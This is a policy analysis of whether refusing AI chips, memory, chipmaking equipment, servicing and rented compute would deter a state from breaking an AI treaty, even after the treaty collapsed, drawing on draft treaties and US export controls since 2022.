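# Cutting off chip supplies as a penalty for breaking an AI treaty, and whether it works after the treaty ends

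## What the penalty is and why it might survive a treaty

Training and running the largest AI models takes huge numbers of specialised processors. Only a few firms, in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, make those processors or the machines and materials needed to produce them. Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would limit AI development, and some of the drafts rely on this small group of suppliers for enforcement, since only states that follow the rules could buy chips.

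Suppose the United States, China and most other countries have agreed not to train AI models above a certain size. In the third year, inspectors find an undeclared data centre in one member state, where engineers are training a model far over the limit. The government there says the evidence is fabricated. The other members suspend their obligations, and the treaty collapses within weeks. The countries that had been supplying the cheating state then refuse to license any more sales to it. New chips stop arriving, foreign technicians stop servicing its chip-making machines, and cloud companies abroad close its accounts.

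That last step is a cut-off, in which supplier states refuse to sell, service or rent AI chips, chip-making equipment or key inputs to the state that broke the treaty. The case is hypothetical because no such treaty exists yet, but the United States and its allies already use the same tool against China for other reasons. Whether the prospect of a cut-off would have stopped the state from cheating depends on how its leaders weighed the loss of future supplies against the chance of reaching a decisive AI capability before anyone else.

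### What the treaty limits, and why it counts chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed draft treaties. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that works on the dangers of advanced AI. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a processor performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from inspectors. The ceiling is low enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, which took about three times as many operations.

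Other schemes are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which cap training, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 once AI matches top human experts, and start again in 2040, according to the summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026).

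Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, which would be more direct, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit the amount of computation used in training instead. That input is usually called compute, which Gan defines as the chips, data centres and electricity that an AI lab runs. Chips are the easiest part for inspectors to count. AI chips are processors made for training and running large models, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend series, and the common unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. The MIRI draft would require any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. It exempts smaller clusters because even 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ ceiling.

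Data centres are easier to hide than chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can identify a data centre of about 10,000 H100-equivalents by its cooling equipment, but that 100 H100-equivalents fit inside an unremarkable 12-metre container. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that engineers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so several modest data centres can do the work of a large one. Chips all come from a few factories, so an agency that watches those factories knows roughly how many chips exist and who bought them, and a government with authority over the factories can decide who gets the next batch.

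### What usually follows when a state cheats

Most writers on AI agreements assume a different penalty, in which one side stops complying once it catches the other cheating. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie treat this response as the main source of stability, because a cheater who is detected quickly gains little before its rival resumes racing too. Gan's formal model includes the same response. In it, a government that discovers a secret advance in time restarts its own development if recovering its position is worth the extra cost and risk. A similar response occurred in arms control in 2019, when the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a 1987 ban on a class of missiles, because it held that Russia was violating it. Russia later dropped the limits as well.

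Restarting AI development in response to a violation requires no third party and no vote, and in Gan's model the threat of it can be enough to keep both sides compliant as long as monitoring is affordable. But it also harms the state that kept its word. That state presumably joined the treaty because it thought an AI race was dangerous, and restarting exposes it to that danger again. No one knows how large the danger is. Gan borrows an illustrative figure from the AI Futures Project, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, and also tries 25 percent. Gan treats both figures as assumptions. Even at 25 percent, an honest government has a strong reason to ignore a small violation, and a state that wants to cheat can count on that.

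The threat of a race is also a weak deterrent because a government that decides to cheat probably already expects a race and has concluded that it would do well in one, particularly with a head start.

A cut-off mainly hurts the violator, which loses access to the suppliers' chips and factories. The suppliers keep both, though losing a customer can cost their firms a great deal of money. In principle, suppliers can also punish the violator this way without resuming dangerous development themselves.

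However, this asymmetry works against buyers. If the United States were the violator, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would have to refuse to supply it, and all of them depend on American protection to some degree. In practice the threat is aimed at China and at states that import nearly all their chips, and Chinese negotiators would surely notice this.

### Why export law outlasts the treaty

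An export control is a national rule that requires a firm to get its government's licence before shipping certain goods to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the rules single out chips by their performance and that the controls also cover chip-making equipment, notably the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. None of these controls was adopted under an AI treaty, so the end of such a treaty would not repeal them.

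Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a long-standing pact on arms and sensitive technology, supplier states agree on common lists of controlled goods, but each licenses its own exports. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes the same structure for AI chips, with shared technical thresholds and national agencies that grant or deny each licence. Those agencies would keep operating even if the shared body dissolved.

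Treaty collapse, meaning the end of the treaty's obligations for all parties, might even leave suppliers freer to refuse sales. While the treaty is in force, they may be bound by a promise to keep selling to members in good standing. That promise ends with the treaty, but the power to refuse remains unless a government has tied its export rule to the treaty.

A recent US rule on remote access, the practice of renting chips in another country's data centre, shows how quickly that power can work. BIS (2026) announced the rule in mid-November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS filed it on 16 November and that it took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo.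 The US did not need any other country's consent. The same rule also restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, which shows that a government can drop a control as freely as it imposes one.

Export controls that stay in force after a treaty ends may still fail to block access to computing power. The American controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after the sale, notice diversion (controlled goods reaching a forbidden user through smugglers or intermediaries) and stop the buyer from renting equivalent computing power elsewhere. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the controls themselves provide no way to do any of these things.

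### Where the idea already appears

Two proposals come close to a cut-off. Article VI of the MIRI draft governs supply. No party may sell or transfer AI chips, or the equipment for making them, unless the coalition's technical agency authorises and tracks the sale. Beyond that, the terms depend on what the goods are and who is buying:

- AI chips that go from one party to another enjoy a presumption of approval.
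- Chip-making equipment enjoys no such presumption, even between parties. Each transfer needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, and the council has to weigh the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the agreement.
- Sales of either to a non-party face a presumption of denial.
- The council may cap the world's yearly production of AI chips, so that no state builds up a stock for a breakout, a push past the limits that is meant to succeed before others can respond.

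Scher and colleagues are stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips because a chip is useful for a few years, while a factory can produce chips for many. Their worst case is a country that joins the treaty, builds a chip industry with foreign machines and then withdraws.

The presumption of denial applies to countries outside the agreement, so a member that cheats keeps its favourable treatment under Article VI until the Executive Council acts. Under Article XI, the council can demand that the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger measures. But it acts by consensus, so as the draft stands, either the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

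The draft covers withdrawal in more detail. A departing state has to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. It then becomes a non-party and faces the presumption of denial. This would work well enough if one state left and the coalition continued without it. If the agreement itself ends, there are no longer any parties or non-parties, and there is no technical agency to authorise or refuse anything. The draft has no provision for supply in that situation.

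The other proposal is the Secure Chips Agreement, from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). It is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose Article III restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that have not accepted international safeguards. A new International AI Agency would write safeguards for AI and check who follows them. Participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant, and would reconsider if that state later complied.

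Here the refusal depends on conduct, so it is much more like a penalty for cheating. It also needs few participants. Belfield names five supplier countries (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) and builds the agreement on export controls they already run, which would remain if the agreement ended. But the agency's finding triggers the refusal. If the agency closed or its members fell out, someone else would have to decide which countries were complying, and with which rules. Belfield doesn't discuss that case, perhaps because the agency would more likely be a group of American allies, without China, than an agreement between rivals that one of them might break.

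The gap is common. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which three include export controls on AI chips and two include controls on the equipment used to make them. They end their own analysis at the detection of a violation, and leave open what response would follow and what would make it a deterrent.

### Four conditions for the threat to work

A cut-off after treaty collapse would deter a government from cheating only if that government expected four things to be true.

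1. The violator loses something it had. Suppliers can't threaten to withhold what they already refuse to sell, and for China that list is long. A treaty that reopened trade would create something to lose. Article VI does this with its presumption of approval, and Belfield points out that the Secure Chips Agreement would offer China a route out of the present controls.

2. The violator can't soon replace it. Belfield argued in 2024 that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, since new generations make old ones obsolete within years or even months, and that a home-grown supply chain was years if not decades away. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view: treating American chips as a permanent chokepoint is out of date, in part because smuggling is reportedly widespread. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that China has an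 emerging chip industry of its own.

3. The loss arrives in time to matter. Chips that a state already owns keep running after the last shipment. If 16 H100s need two years to reach the MIRI ceiling, 10,000 of them need little more than a day. At a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, 100,000 H100s would need about four months. A refused licence won't stop a run like that. It can only limit what comes afterwards, such as a larger successor or more copies of the model at work. The other side's response window, the time in which it can still answer a breakout effectively, may also be short. In Gan's example a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader at the start of the pause, but under six months two years later, because its stock of compute keeps growing in the meantime.

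4. The suppliers keep the cut-off in force. National law lets them do so without obliging them to. Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing* quotes a complaint that the Trump administration was "just simply not enforcing" the AI diffusion rule, a US regulation on worldwide chip sales that was still on the books. A government thinking about cheating would want to know whether the licences would still be refused in three years' time, after an election or two in the supplier countries and a good deal of lobbying from firms that had lost a large customer.

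## Which supplies can be cut off, by whom, and how soon the loss is felt

Supplier states could refuse a violator anything from rented processors to new chipmaking machines, but some refusals would take effect much sooner than others. A cloud company can close an account the same day, while a chipmaker that can't buy a new lithography machine keeps using the ones it has and loses only the growth it had planned for two years later.

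### From a design to a data centre

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon lay out their chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, and often license ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms. *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Lin's guide to lesser-known chokepoints, puts the American share of EDA software at 96 percent. American firms and the British designer Arm together hold 95 percent of the market for licensed blocks. Those shares date from about 2021 and overstate the leverage they give, because software is much easier to move than a machine the size of a bus, and Chinese, Taiwanese, South Korean and European firms also design chips. A violator that lost its EDA licences would probably keep working with the versions it had, and fall behind when the next manufacturing process came in.

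A chip factory, or fab, builds the design layer by layer on silicon discs called wafers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer. The finest patterns require ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. ASML (2026) expects to make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and plans 30 percent more, or about 85, for 2027.

ASML has only one supplier of lenses and mirrors, the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT. ASML's *Strategic report* warns investors that without those optics for a prolonged period, the company would in effect cease to do business. This gives Germany some power over EUV, but blocking optics shipments would halt production for every customer, whereas the Dutch government can deny a licence for one machine going to one buyer.

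Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the generation below EUV, can still produce chips close to the cutting edge. According to Lin, ASML has 91 percent of that market and the Japanese firm Nikon has the other 9. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026, twice its EUV output. The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* reports that an immersion machine costs close to $90 million, compared with more than $200 million for an EUV machine.

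Between lithography steps, other machines lay down thin films (deposition), carve the pattern into them (etching) and check for defects (inspection). The United States and Japan matter more than the Netherlands for these machines. Two American firms, Applied Materials and Lam Research, make 91 percent of plasma deposition tools and 84 percent of the tools that etch conducting layers, by Lin's figures. Two Japanese firms, Tokyo Electron and Screen, make 96 percent of the tools that coat wafers with photoresist, the light-sensitive layer that takes the pattern. An advanced fab needs all of these tools, so the United States or Japan alone could hold up a new production line about as well as the Netherlands could. Control is probably weakest over etching tools, because the Chinese firm AMEC already makes them for TSMC's 7- and 5-nanometre processes, though not for the finest features.

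Japan also dominates chipmaking materials. Closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an anonymous analysis and so a weak source, puts Japan's share of photoresists and wafers at over 90 percent. Fabs use these up continually, so a cutoff would cause shortages once their stocks ran out.

Taiwan's TSMC does about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chip fabrication, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing for AI. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC then mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Only three firms make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). The Machine Behind AI, an anonymous website, puts their market shares at roughly 57, 28 and 15 percent, respectively.

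Cutting off HBM would affect AI chips and very little else, which makes it a better choice than fabrication for a narrow penalty. The four big American designers of AI chips took over 90 percent of the HBM supply by value, but only about 12 percent of the 2025 output of TSMC's advanced lines, which also serve phones and PCs. The three HBM makers are also effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027, so for now they could refuse one customer and sell the same memory to another.

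### How quickly each refusal takes effect

A cutoff at an earlier stage of production takes longer to leave the violator short of chips. Epoch AI estimates that a fab makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. Suppose a violator designs its own chips and TSMC makes them. If TSMC only refused to start new wafers, chips already in production would keep arriving for up to four months. If Taiwan also held finished chips at the border, deliveries would stop that day.

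The table assumes that the violator has no stockpile and that every supplier refuses to provide the item. The times for memory, packaging and fabrication come from Epoch AI's figures for production lags. The other times are rough estimates.

| Supply | Who controls it | Market or output | When the violator feels the loss | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Cloud companies and the governments over them | No reliable total | At once | |
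| Finished AI chips | Mainly US designers, with production in Taiwan | 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide | At the next delivery, within days or weeks | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| HBM | South Korea, United States | $35 billion market in 2025 | About 2 months | Epoch AI |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan (TSMC) | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 | About 2 months | Epoch AI |
| Advanced fabrication | Taiwan (TSMC, about 90%) | 3.2–3.5 million wafers for 2025 | About 4 months | Epoch AI |
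| Photoresist and wafers | Japan (over 90%) | No reliable total | Weeks to months, as stocks run down | Closelooknet |
| Spare parts and servicing | The toolmakers and their governments | €2.8 billion of service and upgrade sales at ASML in one quarter | Gradually, over months | ASML |
| Design software | United States (96%) | No reliable total | At the next chip generation, a year or more | Lin |
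| Deposition, etching and coating tools | United States, Japan | Up to 100% from two firms, depending on the tool | One to two years | Lin |
| Immersion DUV machines | Netherlands (91%), Japan (9%) | About 130 from ASML in 2026 | One to two years | Lin, ASML |
| EUV machines | Netherlands, with German optics | About 65 in 2026 | Two years or more | ASML |

Remote access can be cut off fastest because nothing physical has to move, and the recent American rule on rented chips took only three days to come into force.

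Refusing new orders for ASML's EUV machines would be among the slowest cutoffs to be felt, because ASML has a long order backlog. MacroPolo, an archived research site, puts the time to build one machine at 18 months. ASML (2026) reported in July that it had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and a large number for 2028. By October, even its planned expansion would not fully meet demand, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). An order refused today would therefore probably have been for a machine in 2028, which the fab would then have had to install and bring up to speed. Refusing to ship machines already on order would bring the loss forward, but the violator would still miss only chips it had not yet begun to make.

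It is hardest to predict how soon a fab would feel the loss of spare parts and servicing. Servicing includes repairs, software updates and training (Faisal 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). ASML says it fills more than 99 percent of parts requests within 24 hours, partly by storing parts close to its customers (*Customer support*). This suggests that fabs rely on a steady flow and keep few parts themselves. But the parts ASML stores nearby may well be inside the violator's borders, where the government could seize them. Similarly, ASML says about 95 percent of faults are fixed locally, and some of the engineers who fix them might go to work for the fab if ASML had to leave.

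A violator would miss the manufacturer mainly when machines develop the harder faults. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Damaged DUV Machine in Reverse-Engineering, Called ASML for Help* (2025) offers thin evidence of this, a story from unnamed sources that Chinese engineers broke a DUV machine while taking it apart and had to ask ASML to repair it. American lawmakers also call servicing essential to the tools in Chinese fabs, in a letter quoted by Business Standard (2026), but they want servicing restricted and are hardly neutral. ASML, however, acknowledges in its risk report that customers may do more of the work themselves or hire someone else, and Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* describes Chinese fabs upgrading machines they already own. Output would most likely decline over several months as machines failed one by one, starting with the most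 delicate.

### Cutting machines and cutting chips

A ban on chip sales reduces the compute a violator can add this year, while a ban on sales of chipmaking machines reduces the number of chips it can make in later years. The machine ban does not affect chips the violator already has or production lines already running.

An invented example shows how far apart the two are. A state owns 1 million H100-equivalents. It imports 400,000 a year and makes 100,000 at home, and it plans to double home production every year with foreign machines. Suppose that without those machines its production stays at 100,000, and ignore wear. Its stock, in millions of H100-equivalents, would then grow as follows:

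| | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Chips only | 1.1 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Machines only | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Both | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

In the first year the machine ban has no effect, while the chip ban removes four-fifths of the growth. By the fifth year the machine ban does more damage than the chip ban. A government that expects to reach a decisive capability within 12 months would therefore give little weight to losing machines, but one that expects a contest of five years or longer should fear that loss most. The machine ban would take longer to become the more damaging of the two if domestic production grew more slowly than in the example, and it would never become so for a state that makes no chips.

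Bans on chips and on chipmaking machines also work badly without each other. A state that can't import chips has a strong reason to buy the machines to make them. Chinese chipmakers bought $38 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, two years after the first big American chip controls, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025). The House Select Committee on the CCP found in *Selling the Forges of the Future* that most of the immersion DUV machines ASML sold that year went to China. China now has several hundred DUV machines, and Fedasiuk and Torres, in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), expect them to be capable of printing millions of high-end processors this year. A ban on new machines would leave these running, and the only equipment restriction that could reduce their output is refusing parts and servicing.

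Withholding machines has one advantage for the suppliers, because the trade in machines is much smaller than the trade in chips. Deloitte predicted that buyers would spend at least $30 billion in 2026 on the critical technologies exposed to trade barriers, including EUV machines, and that these technologies would enable an AI chip market of about $300 billion. A supplier state that stops selling machines therefore gives up much less revenue than the chips from those machines would be worth to the violator, particularly since a machine works for years.

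### If China is the violator

China is the country most people have in mind for such a penalty, but existing American rules on chip sales and rented chips have already cut off much of the supply whose loss it would feel quickly. China has never had EUV machines in production, because the United States and its allies denied them. It lost access to HBM at the end of 2024. Epoch AI recounts that Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that December alone, before new American controls closed off the market. The rush of shipments shows that a buyer who expects a ban can delay the shortage by stockpiling.

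Most of the remaining supplies are in the slow half of the table. ASML made 29 percent of its 2025 sales in China and expects about 20 percent this year. Because its total sales have risen so much, 20 percent would still be around €9 billion, only slightly less than in 2025. American and Japanese toolmakers also have a lot to withhold. In 2024 China accounted for as much as 44 percent of Tokyo Electron's revenue and 36 percent of Applied Materials', according to House committee findings reported in Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

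Governments can stop this trade quickly. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted shipments to Hua Hong, one of China's larger chipmakers, by sending letters to American toolmakers, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would go further by covering immersion DUV machines and support for those already delivered. It would give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). The bill had not passed by early December, and the Dutch government opposes it.

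If Congress passed it and the allies went along, China would have even less to lose from breaking a treaty.

Parts for chipmaking machines may matter as much as whole machines. In their letter, the lawmakers ask allies to control every subcomponent that China can't make for itself, because Chinese toolmakers build foreign parts into their own products. Withholding these parts would hurt domestic substitution, the replacement of cut-off imports with home-made goods. But this loss would take the longest of all to be felt, because the shortage would reach toolmakers first, then fabs, then data centres.

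Estimates differ on how long China would stay short. The Next Web reports that the bank UBS thinks China is unlikely to match EUV this decade but could make immersion DUV machines in volume within two to five years. American Affairs (2026) is more optimistic about China, arguing that its ascendancy in chip-making equipment has already begun. On either view, if China broke a treaty under today's terms of trade, its chip industry would grow more slowly for several years, but it would lose very little compute in the first few months. If a treaty reopened trade, finished chips and HBM would matter most, because China would feel their loss soonest.

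### If the United States is the violator

In theory, the United States is very vulnerable to a supply cutoff. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design their AI chips at home, but TSMC makes them. If Taiwan withheld finished chips, those firms would lose nearly all their new supply at once. South Korea could cause a similar shortage within about two months by withholding memory. American fabs also need Dutch lithography machines with German optics, and Japanese coating tools.

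Some American production would continue. Micron makes HBM, though it is the smallest of the three suppliers. According to ASML's July report, Intel is using ASML's newest type of EUV machine in production. TSMC has fabs in Arizona. Siliconeposh's *Geopolitics* (2026), an anonymous web guide, projects that their output will be 80 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025 and that they will have TSMC's 2-nanometre process by 2028. A government willing to break a treaty might also take over a foreign firm's factory on its own soil, though it would still need foreign parts to run it. American companies also already own far more AI chips than their Chinese rivals and would keep using them.

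The main difficulty with cutting off American buyers is that it would hurt the states that did it. TSMC and the Korean memory makers can turn away a Chinese customer and sell the same goods to an American one, but they can't replace their American customers with Chinese ones. By Epoch AI's figures, the four American designers take 80 to 85 percent of TSMC's advanced packaging and nearly all the world's HBM, so refusing them would leave the packaging lines and memory plants with hardly any customers.

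The United States could also respond with its own cut-off. Taiwanese and South Korean fabs run on American deposition and etching tools, and their customers design chips with American software. ASML assembles some of its equipment in Connecticut and California and needs American licences for some of its exports. Washington could stop advanced production in Taiwan within months just by calling American service engineers home. That would also hurt American chip supplies, but the supplier states have fewer chips to use in the meantime than the United States does.

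The suppliers also depend on American protection. If any one of them abandoned the cutoff in the first weeks, the others' losses could be pointless. An American president considering a secret training run would probably give the threat little weight, and it seems unwise to build a treaty that relies on it.

### If a state without a chip industry is the violator

Most countries make neither advanced chips nor the important machines for making them. The equipment half of the table is irrelevant to these countries, because they buy no lithography machines and have no fabs to service. They depend for AI entirely on the half of the table where a cutoff is felt quickly, since they buy their chips abroad or rent them in someone else's data centre.

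Suppose a country has 200,000 H100-equivalents in its own data centres, another 100,000 rented abroad and 100,000 on order. On the day of the cut-off it loses the rented chips, a third of its working compute, and the order never arrives. Its stock can then only shrink as chips fail, while other countries keep buying newer and faster ones. It can't make up the difference at home, openly or in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a hidden fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because of its size and complexity. The country also has nothing that the suppliers need for making chips, so it can't retaliate in kind, although an oil exporter, for example, might find another way to press them.

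China could undermine the penalty by selling chips to the penalized country. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI firms and campaigns for tighter controls, so it has an interest in presenting Huawei as far behind. Although 4 percent of Nvidia's output is little for China, it might be plenty for one small country, if Beijing were willing to leave some of its own demand unmet. Cutting off a small country therefore depends on China either joining in or preferring to keep the chips for itself.

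If China takes part, this is the strongest form of the penalty, because the violator loses its supply from the first day and has no chip industry of its own to replace it. The 200,000 chips already in the country would still run, though, and at the H100 speeds used earlier, they could finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months.

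## Checking the record of chip export controls since 2022

The closest available test of a chip cut-off is the American effort to keep advanced chips out of China, which began in October 2022 and was partly joined by Japan and the Netherlands the next year. According to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the United States wanted to deny China high-end chips, the foreign tools for making its own chips, and the foreign parts for building its own tools. A treaty cut-off would withhold much the same things.

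### What each rule covered and what it missed

The October 2022 rule required a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, computers containing them, and certain machines for making advanced chips. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, which would normally put many sales beyond American law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with this through foreign direct product rules, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) recounts this history and explains that many of the chips depended on such tools.

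But the rule covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes two chips that Nvidia designed for China to stay under this limit, the A800 at 400 gigabytes a second and the H800 at 300. Both were still very capable. Allen (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model on H800s, and reportedly trained an earlier model on A100 chips stockpiled before the controls began. If so, DeepSeek trained both models on chips that American law allowed China to buy at the time.

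The October 2023 rule extended export controls to the A800 and H800. It also required licences for exports to several more groups of countries, to stop chips from reaching China through them, and to any company headquartered in China, wherever it took delivery. It did not address rented chips. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), records a public comment warning that Chinese users could run their work on computers in other countries, perhaps even in the United States. BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do.

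Not everyone followed the part about Chinese companies abroad either, or perhaps understood it. In May 2026, when the licence requirement was already two and a half years old, the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) to clarify that it applied to foreign units of Chinese companies.

The December 2024 rule added high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment, and extended American authority over equipment made abroad. It took effect on 2 December, but memory sellers had until 31 December to comply. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that month. Most of China's trade in immersion DUV machines also continued.

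In that rule, BIS clarified that a software key, including one that renews an existing licence, needs the same permission as the software it unlocks. A supplier state could therefore let a violator's access to controlled design software lapse at the next renewal, whereas otherwise the violator could keep using it until it went out of date.

The interim final rule of November 2026 finally dealt with remote access. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for serving Chinese companies at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, in one data centre or a group of linked ones. One H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. At the speeds used earlier, that many would reach the MIRI ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks. The threshold would therefore be much too loose for a strict treaty, though it may be reasonable for a rule about commercial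 and military rivalry.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports. This gives the US government leverage over chips that have already left the country, at least while their owners want to buy more.

The same rule requires licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American-owned buyers. It also tightens checks at foreign foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. A foundry must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip, and the new rule leaves it fewer ways to show otherwise. The aim is to stop Chinese designers from using front companies to get chips made at TSMC or Samsung.

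Export controls still leave a gap for chips inside the United States. McGuire (2026) notes in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that American law doesn't prohibit selling AI chips to Chinese firms located in the country. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) add in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. This should be one of the easier gaps to close after a treaty violation, because the hardware would be in the United States.

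### How much compute the controls could deny

China has much less compute than the United States, and the size of the gap depends heavily on enforcement. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026 by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. It examines two policies.

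Under what Rhodium calls a transactional approach, Chinese firms can keep renting American AI chips, but only through the large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, the US government polices remote access and smuggling, and withdraws the licences for selling H200 chips to China. Rhodium gives two outcomes for 2030 under each policy, depending on how well China expands its own chip production.

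| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Under strict enforcement, the gap doubles from 6 to 12 times in 2027, while under the other policy it is 7 times that year. If the American total is the same under both, Chinese firms have about 40 percent less compute under strict enforcement. Washington could inflict this large loss within a year or so, mostly by closing channels that its earlier rules had left open or that it had failed to police.

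The figures for 2030 are much less certain. Under strict enforcement, the gap could be anywhere from 5 to 17 times, depending entirely on Chinese production. If China learned to mass-produce chips, strict controls would leave it no further behind than loose controls would if it failed to. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between strict and loose controls, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its technology advisers keep changing.

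The first days of the November rule offer some direct evidence that cutting off rented chips hurts quickly. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent's president told investors that reduced access could lengthen development of a future version of its Hunyuan model. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would have served ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to Southeast Asia.

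All of this happened within about ten days, long before the 90-day deadline for existing data centres. Banks and server makers didn't wait to see how strictly BIS would apply the rule. A treaty violator could expect private firms to behave the same way, and some would probably pull out before their governments told them to. It is too early to say whether the disruption will last, and executives who expect delays have an obvious reason to blame them on Washington.

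### What got through

Companies and smugglers kept moving controlled chips to Chinese users throughout this period, and nobody outside the trade knows how many. The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials suspect of supplying Chinese customers. According to McGuire, who draws on *New York Times* reporting, it became a certified Nvidia partner in November 2023, a few weeks after the rules began to cover Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere. It had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, which sellers could supply without a licence because the buyer was officially Singaporean.

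Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal do-not-sell list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. The Commerce Department did not add the company to its export blacklist, the Entity List, until 23 November 2026. Investigators have not yet established how many chips went where, or whether Nvidia ignored warning signs. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

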